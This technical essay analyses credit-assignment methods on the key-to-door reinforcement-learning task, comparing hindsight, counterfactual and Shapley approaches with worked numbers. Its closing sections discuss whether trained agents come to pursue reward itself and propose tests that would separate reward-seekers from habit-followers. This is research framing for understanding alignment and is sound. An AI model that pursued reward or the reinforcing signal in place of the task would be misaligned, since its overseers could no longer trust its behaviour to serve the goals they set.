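Each update therefore moves the policy towards the key by 2.5 after an episode with an open door, and leaves it unchanged after other episodes. One episode is enough for a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 in both the easy and the hard case, whereas the full return with a baseline needs 16 episodes in the hard case. If the agent takes the key only one time in ten, the credit for taking it is 45 points in successful episodes. Reaching a ratio of 1 then takes 9 episodes, compared with 52 for the full return.

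These figures assume that the network has already learned $h$. It should learn this quickly for the door, because the door opens only after the key is picked up and the training data don't include the apple rewards. Harutyunyan and colleagues train the network to predict the action taken in an earlier state from that state and a later one, using every such pair in an episode. The first two phases of the DeepMind Lab game have 525 steps, which make about 138,000 pairs.

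### When the agent can see the key

Now suppose the agent sees the key in its hand while it collects apples. Every apple state then shows whether the agent took the key in phase 1. For taking the key, the ratio is 2 throughout an episode with the key and 0 throughout one without it, so each apple's reward counts toward the credit with a weight of +1 or −1.

If the apples give a total reward of $D$, the credit for taking the key is $D + 5$ in an episode where the agent takes it and $-D$ in an episode where it doesn't. The average is still right, since $0.5 \times 15 - 0.5 \times 10 = 2.5$, but the credit again includes all the noise from the apples. In the two hard-case episodes from the first section, the credit is +11 when the agent takes the key and collects 6 points of apples, and −22 when it leaves the key and collects 22 points.

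These updates are identical to those of a policy gradient with raw returns and no baseline, so the hard case again needs 41 episodes to reach a ratio of 1, and the easy case needs 26.

The formula's proof assumes that $s_k$ is the complete state, which always includes whether the agent has the key. The state form therefore filters out the apples only if the network's input omits this information. Omitting it is safe as long as the input still shows everything about the early action that affects the reward in that state. Pictures of an apple and of an open door both meet this condition. If the last picture before the prize looked the same with and without the key, the ratio would be 1 there too, and taking the key would receive no credit.

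An agent with a recurrent memory can have the same problem even when the key is invisible. If the hindsight network takes the agent's memory as input, and that memory records the pickup, every apple state reveals the action.

### Conditioning on the return

The return form uses $h(a \mid s_t, G_t)$, the probability that the agent took the action given the return that followed. It gives the chosen action a credit of

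$$\left(1 - \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{h(a_t \mid s_t, G_t)}\right) G_t$$

The ratio is the inverse of the one in the state form. An action that makes the observed return more likely has a ratio below 1, so it receives a positive share of a positive return. The method needs no value function because the term it subtracts serves as the baseline.

Suppose the one-decision agent has a return of 15. This is the average return with the key, while without it the agent would have needed 15 points from apples instead of the usual 10. In the easy case, where the apple total has a standard deviation of 3, the probability that the agent took the key given this return is 0.80, and taking the key receives a credit of 5.6. In the hard case, the probability is only 0.53 and the credit is 0.9.

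With the exact hindsight distribution, the return form does better than a plain baseline in the hard case. When the agent leaves the key and collects 22 points, leaving receives a credit of −6.7, which has the right sign. When the agent takes the key and collects 6 points of apples, taking it receives −0.4, a much smaller error than an advantage estimate with a plain baseline would give for such an unlucky episode.

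In the easy case it does much worse. Leaving the key usually brings a return near 10, and at exactly 10 the credit for leaving is +3.8. Leaving gets positive credit in about 80% of the episodes without the key. The average is −2.5 only because leaving gets very large negative credit in a few episodes. If the agent leaves the key and collects 19 points of apples, $h$ for leaving is 0.026, the ratio is 19 and the credit is about −340.

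| Credit for the key decision | Episodes for a ratio of 1, easy case | Episodes for a ratio of 1, hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Full return minus 12.5 | 1.4 | 16 |
| State form, key hidden in the apple room | 1 | 1 |
| State form, key visible in the apple room | 26 | 41 |
| Return form | 135 | 5 |

The return form also has to learn its hindsight distribution from noisy returns. Telling 0.53 from 0.5 with an error no larger than the difference would take about 250 episodes with returns near 15, compared with about three in the easy case. The return form can therefore learn a usable hindsight distribution in the easy case, where its credits vary wildly, but only a barely usable one where its credits would help.

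Harutyunyan and colleagues prove that the return form is unbiased if every action has some chance of producing every possible return. This condition fails without random apples. An agent that always collects 10 points of apples gets 15 points with the key and 10 without it. Each return then comes from only one action, so $h$ is always 1 for the action taken. The credit becomes $(1-\pi(a_t \mid s_t))\,G_t$, which is positive for both actions. Learning stops when the agent takes the key 60% of the time, because the updates for the two actions then cancel.

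### The original experiments

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested both forms on three small tasks, with 100 runs for each result and no discounting. They compared both forms with an ordinary policy gradient that used a value function.

The Delayed Effect task is the closest to key-to-door. The agent makes one decision and then passes through a chain of states that look the same whichever option it chose. The consequence, a reward or a penalty, appears only in the final state. The states in between can give random rewards with a mean of zero, which act as distractors like the apples in key-to-door but involve no decisions.

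The state form was the most robust to increases in this noise. The return form did about as well as the ordinary policy gradient. Harutyunyan and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of modelling the noisy returns. They sorted returns into three bins for this task and ten for the others, and the results depended on the number of bins.

Another version of the task had no noise, but the agent bootstrapped from the value of a state in the middle of the chain. The ordinary method failed, as expected when the value function cannot distinguish the two histories. The state form learned, which is surprising because an exact hindsight distribution would also give a ratio of 1 in that state, and therefore no credit.

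An appendix attributes the success to the networks learning at different speeds. While the policy favours the worse option, the hindsight network gives it an even higher probability, and the value in the middle of the chain is negative. Multiplying the two discourages the worse option. This helps, at least on this small chain, but it depends on errors in the hindsight distribution, so it is not evidence that the exact ratio would carry credit across the gap.

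The Shortcut task tests whether a method can assign credit to actions the agent did not take. In every state of a chain, the agent can jump directly to the goal or take a step along the longer path, and it loses 1 point per step. If the policy rarely jumps, an ordinary method has few examples showing that jumping is better. The state form can also learn about the jump from episodes in which the agent walked to the goal, and it shifted towards the shortcut faster.

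In the Ambiguous Bandit, each of two actions usually leads to its own state but occasionally leads to the other's, and the two states give random rewards that overlap. Both the state form and the return form learned faster than the policy gradient. When the experimenters hid which state the agent had reached, only the return form kept its advantage. None of these tasks used a large neural network or required the agent to learn a separate rewarded activity during the delay.

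### Unstable ratios

Both forms divide one learned probability by another, so a small error in a small denominator can produce a large error in the credit. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) tried the return form with PPO and found that the ratios varied greatly during training. The agents' scores fluctuated and differed a lot between runs. Limiting the ratios to values between 0 and 1 made training steadier but slower.

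The paper's remedy avoids the direct division. It trains one network to predict the distribution of returns $\chi(z \mid s)$ from a state and another to find a correction $\phi(s,a,z)$ by solving a least-squares problem, whose solution satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{h(a \mid s,z)} = \phi(s,a,z)\,\chi(z \mid s)$$

The method still needs a hindsight network to generate training examples. The standard version retrains all three networks from scratch after every policy update, though updating them up to 50 times less often did little harm.

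The tests of Hindsight-DICE covered grid worlds, a simulated moon landing, and simulated walking and swimming robots, with three runs each. The experimenters withheld every reward until the end of the episode. Hindsight-DICE learned faster and scored higher than PPO and both direct versions in most of these environments, and performed about the same as them on two of the robots. The main tests did not include key-to-door.

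The ratios published for one grid-world state cast doubt on the explanation for these gains. In this state, going left leads into a fire and going right leads to a diamond worth points.

| | Left, return −100 | Right, return −100 | Left, return 69 | Right, return 69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the policy | 0.002 | 0.845 | 0.002 | 0.845 |
| Probability in hindsight | 0.349 | 0.210 | 0.163 | 0.434 |
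| Ratio by direct division | 0.006 | 4.019 | 0.013 | 1.949 |
| Ratio from Hindsight-DICE | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.015 | 0.014 |

The direct ratios give going right a credit of about −65 when the return is 69 and +302 when the return is −100, so they penalize the better action after a good outcome. The hindsight network was probably inaccurate. Correct hindsight probabilities for an action average to the policy's probability of taking it, but both values for going left are far above the policy's 0.002, and both values for going right are far below its 0.845.

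In this state, Hindsight-DICE gives both actions almost the same ratio, so it hardly distinguishes them. The ratios are also close to zero, which makes the credit nearly equal to the return (68 for a return of 69, and −86 for a return of −100). On key-to-door, such credit would include nearly all the noise from the apples.

More generally, limiting the ratio to at most 1 biases the credit for every action that affects the return. The correct ratio in the return form is the overall probability of the return divided by its probability after the action. Its average over the returns that follow the action must be exactly 1. Values between 0 and 1 can average 1 only if they are all 1, which would mean that the action makes no difference to the return. Hindsight-DICE may still be a good practical method for delayed rewards, but its stability seems to come partly from giving up the correction that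 the return form was meant to provide.

### A baseline that knows about the apples

Mesnard and colleagues avoid the ratio altogether. Their *counterfactual credit assignment* subtracts a baseline that may use information from after the action, as long as this information does not depend on the action. Write $\phi_t$ for that information. The update is

$$\Delta\theta = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,\bigl(G_t - V(s_t,\phi_t)\bigr)$$

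In the one-decision example, $\phi$ can be the apple total $D$. The average return given $D$ is $D + 2.5$, because the agent has the key half the time. In the hard-case episode with the key and 6 points of apples, the credit is $11 - 8.5 = +2.5$. In the episode without the key and with 22 points of apples, it is $22 - 24.5 = -2.5$. The credit equals the true advantage in every episode, so every update equals the average update, 1.25. If the agent takes the key one time in ten, some noise remains because pickups are rare, and the ratio reaches 1 after about 7 episodes.

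The update is unbiased if $\phi_t$ is independent of the action given the state $s_t$. Under the same condition, the credit $G_t - V(s_t,\phi_t)$ has no more variance than it would with an ordinary baseline. The phases in key-to-door have fixed lengths, so fetching the key doesn't reduce the time for collecting apples. If it did, the apple total would carry information about whether the agent picked up the key, and a baseline that used the total would remove part of the pickup's effect from the credit.

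The opposite extreme is to let $\phi$ contain the return itself. The baseline would then predict the return perfectly, every action would receive zero credit, and the agent would learn nothing. Partial information about the agent's actions reduces credit without eliminating it. For example, suppose $\phi$ contains the apple total and a clue that is right 90% of the time about whether the agent took the key. The average credit for taking it falls from 2.5 to 0.9, because the baseline now subtracts most of the prize as if it were due to luck.

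Mesnard and colleagues also prove a general result that covers both their method and hindsight credit assignment. If $\phi_t$ depends on the action, multiplying the baseline by $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)/P(a_t \mid s_t,\phi_t)$ removes the bias, provided that $\phi_t$ never rules out an action the policy might have taken. Choosing the return as $\phi_t$ gives the return form. Applying the result to each reward separately, with a later state as $\phi_t$, gives the state form. The correction reintroduces the ratio and its variance, so they prefer to make $\phi_t$ independent of the action.

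### Learning what to leave out

An experimenter could hand the apple total to the baseline, but the agent would then not have discovered for itself what was luck. Mesnard and colleagues train a *hindsight network* to extract $\phi_t$ from the whole episode. It has two aims that pull in opposite directions:

- $\phi_t$ should help the value network predict the return.
- $\phi_t$ should not help a separate classifier guess the action.

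The classifier learns to predict $a_t$ from $s_t$ and $\phi_t$. A penalty then measures how far its prediction differs from the policy:

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s_t)\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s_t)}{P(a \mid s_t,\phi_t)}$$

The penalty is zero when $\phi_t$ gives no information about the action beyond what the policy gives. Training the hindsight network to reduce the penalty removes this information from $\phi_t$, while the classifier is trained to detect any that remains. A weak classifier could miss some of it, so a low penalty does not guarantee independence.

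A one-step task showed how imperfect independence can hurt performance. The agent had to choose a number matching the one it was shown, and its reward included random noise. It then received a signal that mixed information about the noise and its own choice. As the noise grew, the counterfactual method was almost unaffected, while the ordinary policy gradient did much worse. With almost no noise, however, the counterfactual method did worse than the policy gradient because it attributed some of the effect of its choices to luck. Weakening the penalty made the counterfactual method perform much worse.

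*Look Back* measured this bias on a similar task with a policy that chose at random. At the highest noise level, a standard deviation of 60, the counterfactual baseline reduced the variance of the gradient by about 60% compared with no baseline, but its bias was 8.7 times as large as the true gradient. The baseline was the paper's own implementation of a competing method, and a randomly acting policy represents only one stage of training. Still, the result shows that the guarantee for perfectly independent information may not hold for what a network learns.

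### Results on key-to-door

Mesnard and colleagues compared their method with both hindsight forms and an ordinary actor-critic, a policy gradient agent with a learned value function. They used two grid-world versions of key-to-door with 10 apples and a prize of 1 point, and reported the median of 10 runs. In the low-variance version, every apple is worth 1 point. In the high-variance version described earlier, all the apples in an episode are worth either 1 or 10 points.

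| Method | Low-variance version | High-variance version |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual baseline | Solves it | Solves it quickly and consistently |
| Actor-critic | Solves it | Needs about 3 billion steps to open the door 80% of the time |
| State and return forms | Struggle with both the door and the apples | Do worse than the counterfactual baseline |

For an agent that collects every apple and never takes the key, the ideal hindsight baseline is 10 or 100 points, depending on the value of the apples. Subtracting this baseline removes the 90-point effect of luck with the apples, so taking the key and opening the door earns a credit of +1 in both kinds of episode, and leaving the key earns 0.

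The trained network seems to use the apples this way. In a version with attention, the hindsight network attended mostly to the steps just after the agent collected an apple, which revealed the apple's value. It attended very little to the step where the door opened, which would have revealed the key.

The failures of the two hindsight forms in the low-variance version are harder to explain, because there is little noise to overcome. Mesnard and colleagues suggest that both forms rely heavily on an accurate hindsight classifier and are not guaranteed to reduce variance. Their set-up may have made matters worse, because the classifier for the state form read the agent's recurrent memory, which could hold a record of the key and so bring the apple rewards back into the credit estimate.

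The return form does not meet the condition for unbiasedness in a game this regular. Without discounting, an agent that collects all 10 apples gets 11 points with the key and 10 without it, so one can tell from the return whether it took the key. With a perfect hindsight classifier, training would move the agent towards taking the key in $11/21$ of episodes, or about 52%, and no higher. This calculation applies only late in training, because the agent's apple-picking adds some variation to the return while it is still learning.

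The same paper has a second test with unrelated rewards, a task-interleaving game. The agent chooses between two coloured squares in one room and receives the reward for its choice in a later room, with other choices and rewards in between. Two of the six kinds of choice are worth 80 and 100 points, and the other four are worth 2 to 10.

The counterfactual method learned all of the tasks within 500 million steps. The actor-critic learned only the two valuable ones, even after 2 billion steps, and the hindsight forms learned almost nothing on the others. Key-to-door has one long delay, whereas here the rewards from several decisions overlap. Because the counterfactual method worked in both settings, its success in key-to-door is less likely to have depended on something peculiar to the apple room.

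### Conditioning on the reward

The state form goes wrong when the key is visible because the later state contains more than the credit calculation needs. It shows whether the agent has the key as well as whether there is an apple to collect. Harutyunyan and colleagues mention a variation that conditions on a later reward instead. *Would I Have Gotten That Reward?* (Meulemans and colleagues, 2023) proposed COCOA, which measures an action's contribution to a rewarding outcome in this way.

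For an outcome $u$, the weight on the reward is

$$w(s,a,u) = \frac{P(a \mid s,u)}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1$$

If $u$ is the size of the reward, a 1-point apple has a weight of 0 because it is equally likely with and without the key. This holds even if the agent can see the key in its hand. The 5-point prize comes only if the agent has picked up the key, so its weight is +1 for taking the key and −1 for leaving it. The one-decision example again needs a single episode for a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.

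The credit is correct on average if $u$ contains everything about the early action that affects the expected reward. The size of the reward always meets this condition. The complete state does too, but it also contains other information about the action, which adds noise. The best outcome to condition on predicts the reward and reveals as little else as possible.

The size of the reward can be too crude for this purpose. In the low-variance game, an apple and the prize are both worth 1 point. An agent that collects all 10 apples and takes the key half the time gets 11 one-point rewards in each episode with the key and 10 in each episode without it. If the network is not also given the time of the reward, each of these rewards has a weight of about 0.05 for taking the key. The credit is still correct on average, but it is spread over every apple, and the network has to learn a small difference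 in probability. Adding a description of the object that gave the reward would separate the door from the apples again.

### Replaying an episode with a different action

A counterfactual baseline estimates what the agent would have scored on average with the same luck. *Look Back* instead trains a *counterfactual world model*, a simulator that predicts how an episode the agent has played would have gone with different actions. If the agent didn't pick up the key and found apples worth 22 points, the model predicts an episode in which the agent picked up the key and found the same apples.

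The real episode and several altered copies form a group, and each one's credit is its return minus the average return of the others, as in RLOO. Suppose the agent left the key behind and got a return of 22, and the model generates two copies in which it takes the key and one in which it doesn't. If the agent collects the same apples each time, the returns are 22, 27, 27 and 22. The credits are +3.3 for taking the key and −3.3 for leaving it, whatever the apples were worth. With an ordinary simulator, each copy would have different apples, so the credits would still contain noise from the apple rewards.

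The method is unbiased if the model's counterfactuals are exact and the policy makes fresh random choices in the copies. Several accounts of what would have happened can fit the same game. Any of them gives an unbiased estimate, but some reduce the variance more than others.

Sharing the luck between copies does not remove all the noise. In the linear version of key-to-door, the agent receives a distractor reward only if it picks up the distractor. The copies share the values of these rewards, but the policy chooses separately in each copy whether to pick up each distractor. While the agent is still undecided about the distractors, its total reward differs between copies for reasons unrelated to the key. The method can increase the variance when luck mostly determines which action is better. In a small test built to show this, its variance was 3.45 times that of independent copies.

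The experimenters ran each method on linear key-to-door with five random seeds, for about 2 million environment steps. Episodes last 43 steps. Each result is a success rate over 512 test episodes, presumably the share in which the agent collected the treasure, which requires taking the key and opening the door.

| Method | Success rate | Spread over five seeds |
|---|---|---|
| *Look Back* with a learned counterfactual model | 98.2% | ±0.7 |
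| PPO | 98.1% | ±1.9 |
| *Look Back* with the real simulator | 95.8% | ±1.2 |
| Baseline given future random inputs | 40.3% | ±18.8 |
| Hindsight mean actor-critic | 12.8% | ±6.0 |

The last two methods also use information about the environment's future randomness. The hindsight mean actor-critic plans with full access to the rules of the game, and the paper attributes its low score to the extra environment steps this planning takes. Results for the reward-conditioned version of COCOA varied considerably more across seeds than those of the leading methods.

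PPO, a standard method with no special treatment of luck, did as well as the counterfactual models within the same number of steps, so this version of the task is probably too easy to show whether counterfactual credit is necessary. The learned model allowed about four times as many policy updates as the real simulator for the same number of environment steps, which could explain why it slightly outperformed the simulator, whose counterfactuals are exact.

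Task interleaving separated the methods more clearly. After about 1 million steps, the method in *Look Back* had a success rate of 99.99% with the learned model and 99.7% with the real simulator. On the same task, RLOO scored 82.0% alone and 93.6% with an ordinary learned simulator.

The learned model for key-to-door needed *paired data*, which show the outcomes of different actions under the same random events. The dataset had 77,056 transitions, including 44,032 for training. A simulator can produce such pairs by reusing its random numbers, but an agent in the real world cannot go back and try a different action with the same randomness.

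*Look Back* also describes a method that doesn't need pairs. The method trains an ordinary simulator based on a diffusion model, which generates pictures from random noise. It then recovers the noise that would have produced an observed picture and runs the model again with the same noise and a different action. The recovered noise should contain no information about the original action, for the same reason that a counterfactual baseline should not.

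In the Chrome Dino game, where the agent jumps or ducks to avoid obstacles, a classifier could identify the original action from the recovered noise 98% of the time. From the altered pictures, it could identify the action no better than from the preceding frame alone, and the measured bias was small. Agents trained this way hit fewer obstacles on average than those trained with independent simulations. But Chrome Dino rewards an action soon after the agent takes it, so the test does not show whether counterfactuals built without paired data can assign credit across a long distractor phase with its own rewards.

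## Which computations the reward strengthens

The methods described so far give each step a number, and the better ones give the key step its true advantage. A larger number makes a larger update, but which parts of the network change depends on the network. "Credit" can therefore mean three different things:

- a number attached to a time step, such as +2.5 for the step where the agent takes the key
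- a change in the probability of an action, such as taking the key more often
- a change in an internal computation, such as a circuit that recognises keys and steers towards them

### From a number to a circuit

The policy gradient turns the first kind of credit into the other two. If $c_t$ is the credit at step $t$, $h_t$ the network's internal state and $\eta$ the learning rate, that step changes the weights by

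$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, c_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t)$$

Suppose the agent in the one-decision example has a detector for keys, one for room corners and one for apples. Its log-odds of taking the key are the weighted sum of the three outputs. In phase 1 the key and corner detectors output 1 and the apple detector outputs 0. All weights start at zero, so the agent takes the key half the time. With a credit of +2.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, taking the key raises the key and corner weights by $0.1 \times 2.5 \times 0.5 = 0.125$ each and leaves the apple weight unchanged. The probability of taking the key rises to 0.56.

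The corner detector's weight rises as much as the key detector's, although corners play no part in opening the door. Only episodes in which the agent sees a corner without a key can separate the two. Neither detector had influenced the choice, because both weights were zero and the agent took the key by chance. The update created their connections to the choice. If the corner detector had started with a negative weight, making the agent less likely to take the key, the update would still have raised that weight.

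Credit at one step can change behaviour at another if the two steps share weights. The effect of an update at the door, step $T$, on the key decision is approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(\text{take} \mid h_0) \approx \eta\, c_T\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_T \mid h_T) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi(\text{take} \mid h_0)$$

The dot product is zero if the two decisions use separate weights. If one weight controls walking towards whatever object is ahead in every room, a credit of +2.5 for walking to the door raises that weight by 0.125, and the probability of walking to the key rises from 0.5 to 0.53. The agent could start fetching keys even though the key step received no credit. It would also start walking towards irrelevant objects, so counting those visits would help detect the effect.

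Backpropagation through time also lets the reward change earlier computations. In a recurrent network, each internal state depends on the one before, so the gradient for the door action includes terms for how the network processed phase 1. These terms change what the network stores about the key. They do not train the choice of actions in phase 1, as Hung and colleagues object. But the policy uses the same internal state to choose those actions, so a change in what the network stores can still alter them as a side effect.

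In Hung and colleagues' memory agent, the policy, the value function and image reconstruction all use the same state summary. Training on a value-prediction error at the door therefore changes the network that processes the image of the key. The agent can become better at recognising keys before it has learned to pick them up.

### Where each method puts the credit

The table compares the methods on the one-decision example, using only the half of episodes in which the agent takes the key. It shows the average credit that comes from the prize, excluding random variation in the apple rewards. Each later step offers two moves that make no difference, and all learned quantities are exact except where noted.

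| Method | Key step | Apple steps | Last steps before the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full return minus a baseline that ignores the key | +2.5 | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| The same, discounted at 0.96 | +0.2 | +0.2 rising to +2.4 | +2.4 |
| One-step bootstrapping, value function without memory | 0 | 0 | +2.5 |
| One-step bootstrapping, value function that knows about the key | +2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Trace with $\gamma\lambda = 0.891$, value function without memory | +0.0025 | Rises to +2.2 | +2.5 |
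| Temporal value transport, one read head | +2.0 | +0.2 rising to +2.4 | 0 once the agent recalls the key |
| RUDDER, key noticed at the pickup | +2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| RUDDER, key noticed only at the door | 0 | 0 | +2.5 |
| Synthetic returns without the ordinary reward | +2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Hindsight, state form, key hidden among the apples | +5 | 0 | 0 |
| Hindsight, return form | +2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Counterfactual baseline | +2.5 | 0 | 0 |

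The state form gives +5, but its average update is the same as with +2.5 elsewhere, because it gives no credit in episodes without the key.

When only the last steps receive credit, the update strengthens the computations active shortly before the reward. Using the full return strengthens everything the agent did in a successful episode, and the irrelevant changes cancel only over many episodes. Methods that assign credit to the step where the agent picks up the key strengthen whatever computations were active at that step.

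Walking to the door can be necessary even when its credit in the last column is zero. If the agent always walks to the door when it has the key, walking gets a credit of 0, but stopping short would get −5.

### When several actions share the credit

The true advantage is the natural standard for crediting a single decision. But if a reward needs two actions, methods with the same average update can divide the credit between those actions differently. Li and colleagues use the Shapley value, a game-theory rule for dividing a payoff among people who earned it together. They replay an episode with some actions replaced by those of a *baseline policy* and measure how much the return falls. An action's credit is its average effect on the return across all combinations of other replacements.

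The 5-point door needs two keys, and the agent takes each one half the time. If the agent's own policy is the baseline, replacing one pickup loses 2.5 points on average, and replacing both loses 3.75. The second replacement therefore adds a loss of 1.25, and each pickup gets 1.875 points of credit, the average of 2.5 and 1.25. RUDDER assigns 1.25 to the first pickup and 2.5 to the second. Both methods assign 3.75 in total.

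Li and colleagues show how much the choice of baseline affects credit on DoorKey, the MiniGrid task with a key and a door but no distractor phase. They calculated the credit for each step of an optimal 13-step route through a five-by-five grid. With a baseline that acts at random, nearly every step got the same credit, because a random agent would probably get any of them wrong. Credit declined after the door opened, since a random agent that close to the goal sometimes reaches it by chance.

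The second baseline was a navigator that takes the shortest path to the goal and ignores walls. It would have taken the same steps after the door, so those steps got almost no credit. Picking up the key, opening the door and the steps in the first room that the navigator would not have taken shared the credit equally. With either baseline, picking up the key got about as much credit as opening the door five steps later. The route and the reward were the same with both baselines, so these numbers measure an action's effect relative to an alternative policy, not what the network computed when it chose the action.

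On key-to-door, luck with the apples would also affect this credit. Li and colleagues' replays reuse the recorded rewards only while the states and actions match the original episode, then draw new ones. The state includes whether the agent has the key, so a replay without the key would draw new apple rewards. In the two hard-case episodes, the credit averaged over many replays would be +0.5 for taking the key when the apples gave 6 points, and +3.5 for leaving it when they gave 22. The credit for leaving the key would still have the wrong sign. The hard case would need about 4 episodes to reach a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, compared with 16 for the full return, but each episode would need many replays.

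### Saliency, memory reads and value curves

Hung and colleagues examined their trained agent with a *saliency map*, which shows how strongly a network's output responds to small changes in each pixel. They calculated the gradient of the predicted value with respect to the phase 1 image and shaded each pixel by the size of its gradient. The key stood out clearly from the rest of the room.

This is good evidence that the value function responds to the key. It is much weaker evidence about why the agent walks to the key, because actions are selected from the policy, a separate output of the network, without using the predicted value. Applying the same calculation to the probability of turning towards the key would be more informative.

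Gradients can also misrepresent how much a feature matters, because they measure only the effect of small changes. Suppose the predicted value contains a term $3.6\,\sigma(10k - 5)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $k$ is 1 when a key is visible and 0 otherwise. Removing the key lowers the prediction by about 3.55, but the gradient at $k = 1$ is only 0.24. A wall pattern that contributes half a point through a linear term has a gradient of 0.5. The wall would look about twice as important as the key on a saliency map, even though removing the key changes the prediction about seven times as much as removing the wall pattern.

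Memory reads provide a different kind of evidence. When the agent made its final choice in Active Visual Match, its read weights were highest for moments when it had faced the coloured square. Temporal value transport is designed to use these weights to assign credit, but they do not show which part of a retrieved record the agent used. For example, a record of picking up the key also contains the rest of the image and the previous action and reward.

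A high read weight also does not show that an earlier action deserves credit. In Passive Visual Match, the agent reads its memory of the first few steps, when it saw the square without having to act. In Mesnard and colleagues' counterfactual method, attention goes mostly to the apples so that the baseline can remove their effect from the credit.

The TVT agent's value predictions rise above the discounted reward in phase 1, whereas the same agent's predictions without transport closely match it. This difference shows only that transported reward reaches the value function. The agent's path to the key is better evidence that transport changed the policy.

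The spike in synthetic returns that Raposo and colleagues found at the key pickup has a similar limitation. It shows which state the reward model credits, but not whether the policy learned to recognise the key, its colour or some other feature that leads the agent to it.

### A habit that replaces the key

Two agents can behave identically during training and still rely on different computations. Suau (2025) shows this in *Breaking Habits* with Key2Door, a corridor of seven locations numbered 0 to 6, with a key at the start and a door at the end. The agent starts at location 2, moves left or right, and sees its location and whether it has the key. It earns 1 point for reaching the door with the key and nothing for reaching it without the key, and it loses 0.01 points with each step.

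An agent that has learned the task fetches the key first and then walks to the door. It therefore always has the key when it reaches location 6, and can learn to move right from there without checking for the key. Suau tested this by starting agents at location 6 without the key. The correct move is to go back for it, but an agent that relies on its location heads for the door.

Whether agents learned this habit depended on which form of credit they were trained with. Suau used either raw action values, $Q(s,a)$, or advantages, with ten random seeds for each. Agents trained with advantages did well from both starting points, while those trained with raw values did poorly when they started without the key. The table gives the credits Suau calculated at location 6 for a value function whose only input is the location.

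| | Random policy | Best action 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the agent has the key | 83.2% | 99.9% |
| Raw value of going right with the key | 1 | 1 |
| Raw value of going right without it | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage of going right with the key | +0.305 | +0.006 |
| Advantage of going right without it | −0.695 | −0.994 |

With raw values, every trip with the key strengthens "go right at location 6" by the same amount, while going right without the key gets zero credit and so produces no update. With advantages, going right with the key gets almost no credit once the agent does it reliably, and the rare mistake of going right without it gets a large penalty. The average update is the same either way. The difference arises because each batch contains few episodes, often none without the key. Larger batches reduced the problem on Key2Door.

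Many implementations of PPO *normalise* the advantages in each batch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. In Suau's tests, this brought the habit back. For example, if a batch contains only steps at location 6 with the key, normalising raises the credit for going right from 0.006 to about 0.33.

Suau also compared each policy's action probabilities at the same location, with and without the key. Advantage-trained agents relied more on the key. In another task, the Frozen T-Maze, Suau flipped the signal that shows which way to turn and left the rest of the input unchanged. The agent trained on raw values largely ignored the signal except at the start. Changing one input and measuring the response gives better evidence of cause than a saliency map, although it does not identify the circuit involved.

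Suau used environments designed to expose such habits and drew no conclusions about more complex environments. Key2Door has no distractor phase, and its agents can go back for the key. In phase 3 of Hung and colleagues' task, the agent cannot go back, so walking to the door without checking for the key is the right policy rather than a bad habit.

### Reward as reinforcement or as a goal

An agent that reliably fetches the key could be following separate habits, pursuing the prize, or pursuing reward itself. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that trained agents do not generally come to pursue reward. Turner defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. Turner expects training to strengthen computations about the task, such as recognising litter and putting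 it away, because those are active when reward arrives.

Turner considers an agent rewarded for putting away litter in a blue room. Training could in principle make the agent want blue walls, since these also accompany every reward, so Turner asks why anyone should expect it to want reward in particular. Selecting agents that earn reward also selects for everything that reliably goes with it. In key-to-door, the open door, the prize and the points always occur together, so success in training cannot show which of them the agent pursues.

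Turner originally wrote in the essay that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. He later withdrew this as a general claim about policy gradients and wrote instead that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. The correction matters because, in the example with three detectors, the update strengthened a connection that had played no part in the choice. Turner also notes that a network more easily learns behaviour that builds on what it already does, so an agent that runs from wolves can quickly learn to run from bears. The dot product in the earlier formula measures this kind of overlap.

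Another later note limits the essay to policy gradient methods that do not plan with a model of the environment. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024), an online forum question, reports the writer gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The objection is strongest for agents that choose each action by searching for the highest predicted reward. Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined this way, maximises reward, but considers it irrelevant to practical training. Most key-to-door agents learn by policy gradient, so the essay applies to them. Their reward predictions affect how they learn but are not used to choose their actions.

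Turner also concedes that training on many different tasks could favour a desire for reward, because reward might be the only thing the tasks have in common. The essay leaves open how the argument applies to language models. These models learn from text first, so they may already have a concept of reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) divides the rival hypothesis further, distinguishing agents that seek the reward of the whole episode from agents that seek the return that reinforces their current action. The two are usually hard to tell apart, but temporal value transport can separate them. With three read heads and an 8-point penalty for taking the key, the learning rule favours taking it, although this loses 3 points over the episode. An agent that seeks the episode's reward would leave the key. An agent that seeks the return on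 its action would take it, but so would an agent with a simple key-taking habit, so this test alone cannot identify the second kind of reward seeker.

### What the hypotheses predict

The table gives predictions for a trained agent that can no longer learn. In the tests with a signal, the agent has already learned what the signal means from other tasks without the key. In every test, the agent loses half a point for taking a key, so it has a reason to leave a useless one.

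| Situation | Separate habits | Pursues the prize | Pursues reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent already has a key, and there is another in the room | Takes it | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| A signal shows that there will be no door | Takes the key | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| A signal shows that the prize will be worth no points | Takes the key | Takes the key | Leaves it |
| The agent can have the prize without points, or points without the prize | Approaches whichever looks more familiar | Chooses the prize | Chooses the points |

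Turner's hypothesis is compatible with either of the first two columns. In ordinary key-to-door, a habit of approaching keys is enough to earn the full reward, so training gives the agent little reason to think about the door in the first room. That habit would not be enough in a game where different doors need different keys and the door is shown at the start.

The credit method has a limited effect on these predictions. Methods that correctly credit the key step make the same average update there, so on average they strengthen the same computations. They can still produce different agents because of noise, as Suau's results show, or because some also credit other steps. If a method assigns all the credit at the door, every hypothesis predicts that the agent seeks the door, and any key-seeking would have to come from chance or shared weights.

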